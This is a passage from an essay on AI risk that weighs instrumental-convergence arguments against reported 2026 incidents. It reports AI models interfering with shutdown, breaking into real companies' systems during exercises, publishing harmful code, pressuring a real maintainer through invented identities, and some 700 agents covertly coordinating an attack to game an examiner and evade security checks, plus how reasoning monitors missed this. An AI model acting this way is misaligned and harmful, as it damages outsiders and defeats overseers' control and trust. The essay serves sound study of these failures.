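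In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine Bostrom's list. He found that even an agent with randomly chosen goals would be biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but he found no such bias towards the other items on the list. He concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. The argument is still a good reason to check for these tendencies, though it gives little reason to be confident that they will be strong.

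An essay in Persuasion objects to a different idea, that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals". The robot in Omohundro's example never acquires a new final goal. Its makers gave it the goal of winning at chess, and the trouble comes from how it pursues that goal.

### Would engineers build in limits?

Most of the sceptics would probably have answered that no sensible engineer would build the greenhouse program without limiting what it may do. Omohundro partly agreed, since he described the AI drives he proposed as tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. The disagreement is about how hard it is to counteract them.

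The owner of the greenhouse could deduct five percentage points from the program's score if it touches the switch. The program would then leave the switch alone, because it stands to gain only 4.5 points by touching it. But it could gain the same 4.5 points by locking the door or persuading the owner to take a holiday, and the owner would have to think of these actions to forbid them.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, among them Stuart Russell, looked for a more general solution in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017). They proposed leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose that it is considering an action with a 60 per cent chance of helping its owner by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. On average, acting at once is worth

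0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the owner, who knows which case applies and will turn the machine off to prevent the harm, is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch working. That reason gets weaker if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the machine does better by acting on its own once e exceeds 0.4. It also has no reason to wait if it is already certain about what the owner wants.

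This shows that the limit the sceptics had in mind is possible in principle, but only if a machine's designers can specify its goal. Developers of language models cannot do that. Instead, they train a model, test how it behaves and train it again.

Palisade Research, a non-profit group, tested this directly in 2025. It gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100, and still did so in 7 out of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the interference stopped if the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The models had apparently treated the shutdown as an obstacle to their task, much as the greenhouse program would. These results give some support to both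 sides, though only a few mathematics problems were at stake.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers reported that AI agents had entered real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic has described four such incidents, involving four different Claude models. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside firm had mistakenly left the exercises connected to the internet. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

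Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the fictional target had the same name. It copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased model concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it found that it was not. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

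The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public code library used by programmers worldwide. The library's operators removed the software in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

On 30 July, Anthropic described these incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, but it withdrew that judgment six weeks later. It had shown each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. When Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that people might be harmed, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called this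 biased reasoning and also faulted the model for recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 invented identities to put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project, who did not accept its harmful code. In later reruns, it often continued after AISI had told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When Anthropic reran the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began this attack in 83 per cent of reruns, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13 per cent. According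 to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI saw "potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated anything so severe. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore covers its own four incidents and not this one.

Kumari also mentions a similar case with Meta's model Muse Spark, and Google has confirmed that a Gemini model entered real companies' systems during testing. Counting OpenAI, four developers have now had such cases, so the cause can hardly be peculiar to one company's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

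### Seven hundred agents

In the largest incident, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a security test, each supposedly in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

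Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours they found a way to cheat, but they expected an automatic examiner to look through their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this examiner worked. OpenAI had never set one up, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR's findings allow a rough test of instrumental convergence. The investigators had AI agents sort the reasons given by 100 participants who joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the examiner, and 66 in getting shared infrastructure or login details that might have wider uses. That resembles the pursuit of resources on Bostrom's list, although METR had little time to check the sorting. The agents' behavior fits self-preservation less well. Some risked or ended their own runs to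 get information for the others. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and gave up its run. Instrumental convergence explains why such an agent would stop protecting itself, but not why it would help the others. One researcher suggested that OpenAI's training in cooperation might explain why the agents followed one another's requests.

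The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be manipulative. But such doubts seldom changed what the agents did. METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none that did. The agents frequently tried to get past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR warned that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and could not rule out that it had lied.

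### Bad engineering or a bad sign?

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford University (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), has argued that artificial general intelligence may already exist. But in an interview with Mounk he put extinction by AI in the same category as a landing by hostile aliens, and called the Hugging Face incident a "total failure of the test environment". OpenAI had turned off its safety controls, as it had to for such a test, and then failed to contain the result. He compared this to cutting a car's brake line and finding that the car crashes. He thinks the company's talk of agents that "broke out" distracts from its "incompetence and negligence".

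He has a lot of support. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, traces the incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can reduce. McKerchar, writing for the security firm Sophos, makes a similar argument in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes that incident to poor governance. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI listed five possible contributing factors in its own case, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

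OpenAI's account also supports this side. One of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a security alert on 5 July did not realise what this meant. The company fixed part of the problem and resumed testing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

Some of the public discussion deserved Jerry Kaplan's impatience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". The mathematician Ann Dooms criticised this way of talking, according to VUB, the Brussels university where she is a professor. Words like "sacrifice" make it easy to imagine a shared culture behind what may be a habit learned in training. But Kaplan's remark that the thousand agents were one program running many times is less reassuring than he intends, because copies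 of a program share its faults. More than 90 per cent of the agents that had been active on the message board for some hours joined the attack soon after it began. It is hard to imagine so many human employees doing so without one of them alerting a manager.

The engineering account explains very well how the agents were able to reach real systems, but less well why they attacked them. A company that leaves its safe open has been careless, but it will still want to know why the cashier took the money. Anthropic accepts both criticisms of its own incidents, acknowledging that a mistake in the outermost layer of protection exposed misconduct by the models that its pre-release checks had missed.

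As far as anyone can tell, none of this conduct required consciousness or a desire for power. The agents were trying to pass a test. The evidence from 2026 is against Searle and Brooks on the narrow question of whether a machine can do deliberate, sustained harm without malice. It also weakens Pinker's inference that machines without ambition are safe, though his 2026 letter already counted inadequately constrained agents among the real dangers.

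It is much less clear what the incidents show about extinction. They damaged computer systems, and people could still stop them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The last step of the argument, in which a far more capable machine defeats people who are trying to stop it, remains untested. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Her concern makes sense if later systems are more capable and have the same faults, so the important question is whether developers can remove those faults in time.

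### How fixable are the faults?

Anthropic built mock versions of the incidents to measure how often its models would misbehave. In one set, the model had a security exercise it could not complete within the rules, and Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In another, the model had ordinary programming or data tasks it could not finish without going beyond the limits of its test environment.

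| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The right-hand column is encouraging, since the newest models try to leave much less often and Mythos 5.1 did not try at all. But Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises, so fixing the first problem did not fix the second. The absolute figures are probably too high, because the program that ran the exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also caused severe harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in these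 tests.

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 is evidence against the assumption that engineers will build in limits as a matter of course. One such limit was an early set of training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. It was unsure of their value, and it chose the version without them because employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers that a mistake, and has found that a version trained on a broader set of the exercises shows much less biased reasoning.

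Supervision has a similar weakness. The essay in Persuasion argues that computers are more transparent than ever, because anyone can click on a chatbot's "thinking" and read its deliberations. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads this reasoning, it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. However, the filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three of the incidents that it studied in depth, and its newer monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Jerry Kaplan is therefore right that known precautions could have prevented what happened.

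The two interpretations lead to different expectations, and the next few years should provide some evidence.

| | If the trouble was mainly engineering and supervision | If the trouble lies in how the systems pursue goals |
|---|---|---|
| Properly isolated tests | Break-ins stop, even as models become more capable | Models get out of environments that engineers set up correctly |
| Everyday use with safeguards on | Such conduct stays very rare | It appears in ordinary work |
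| Unfamiliar situations | Models that have learned to stop at a limit also stop at new ones | Each correction works only for cases like those in training |
| Aims beyond the task | Agents stop when the task ends or a person tells them to | Agents gather resources or evade shutdown for the sake of later tasks |

Results from outside the laboratory will be stronger evidence than results from inside it. Anthropic warns that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, in which case developers would see what the left-hand column describes whether or not it was true. Mythos 5 instead mistook the real internet for a test and behaved worse. Developers therefore learn little from good behaviour in an exercise unless they also know whether the model thought the exercise was real.
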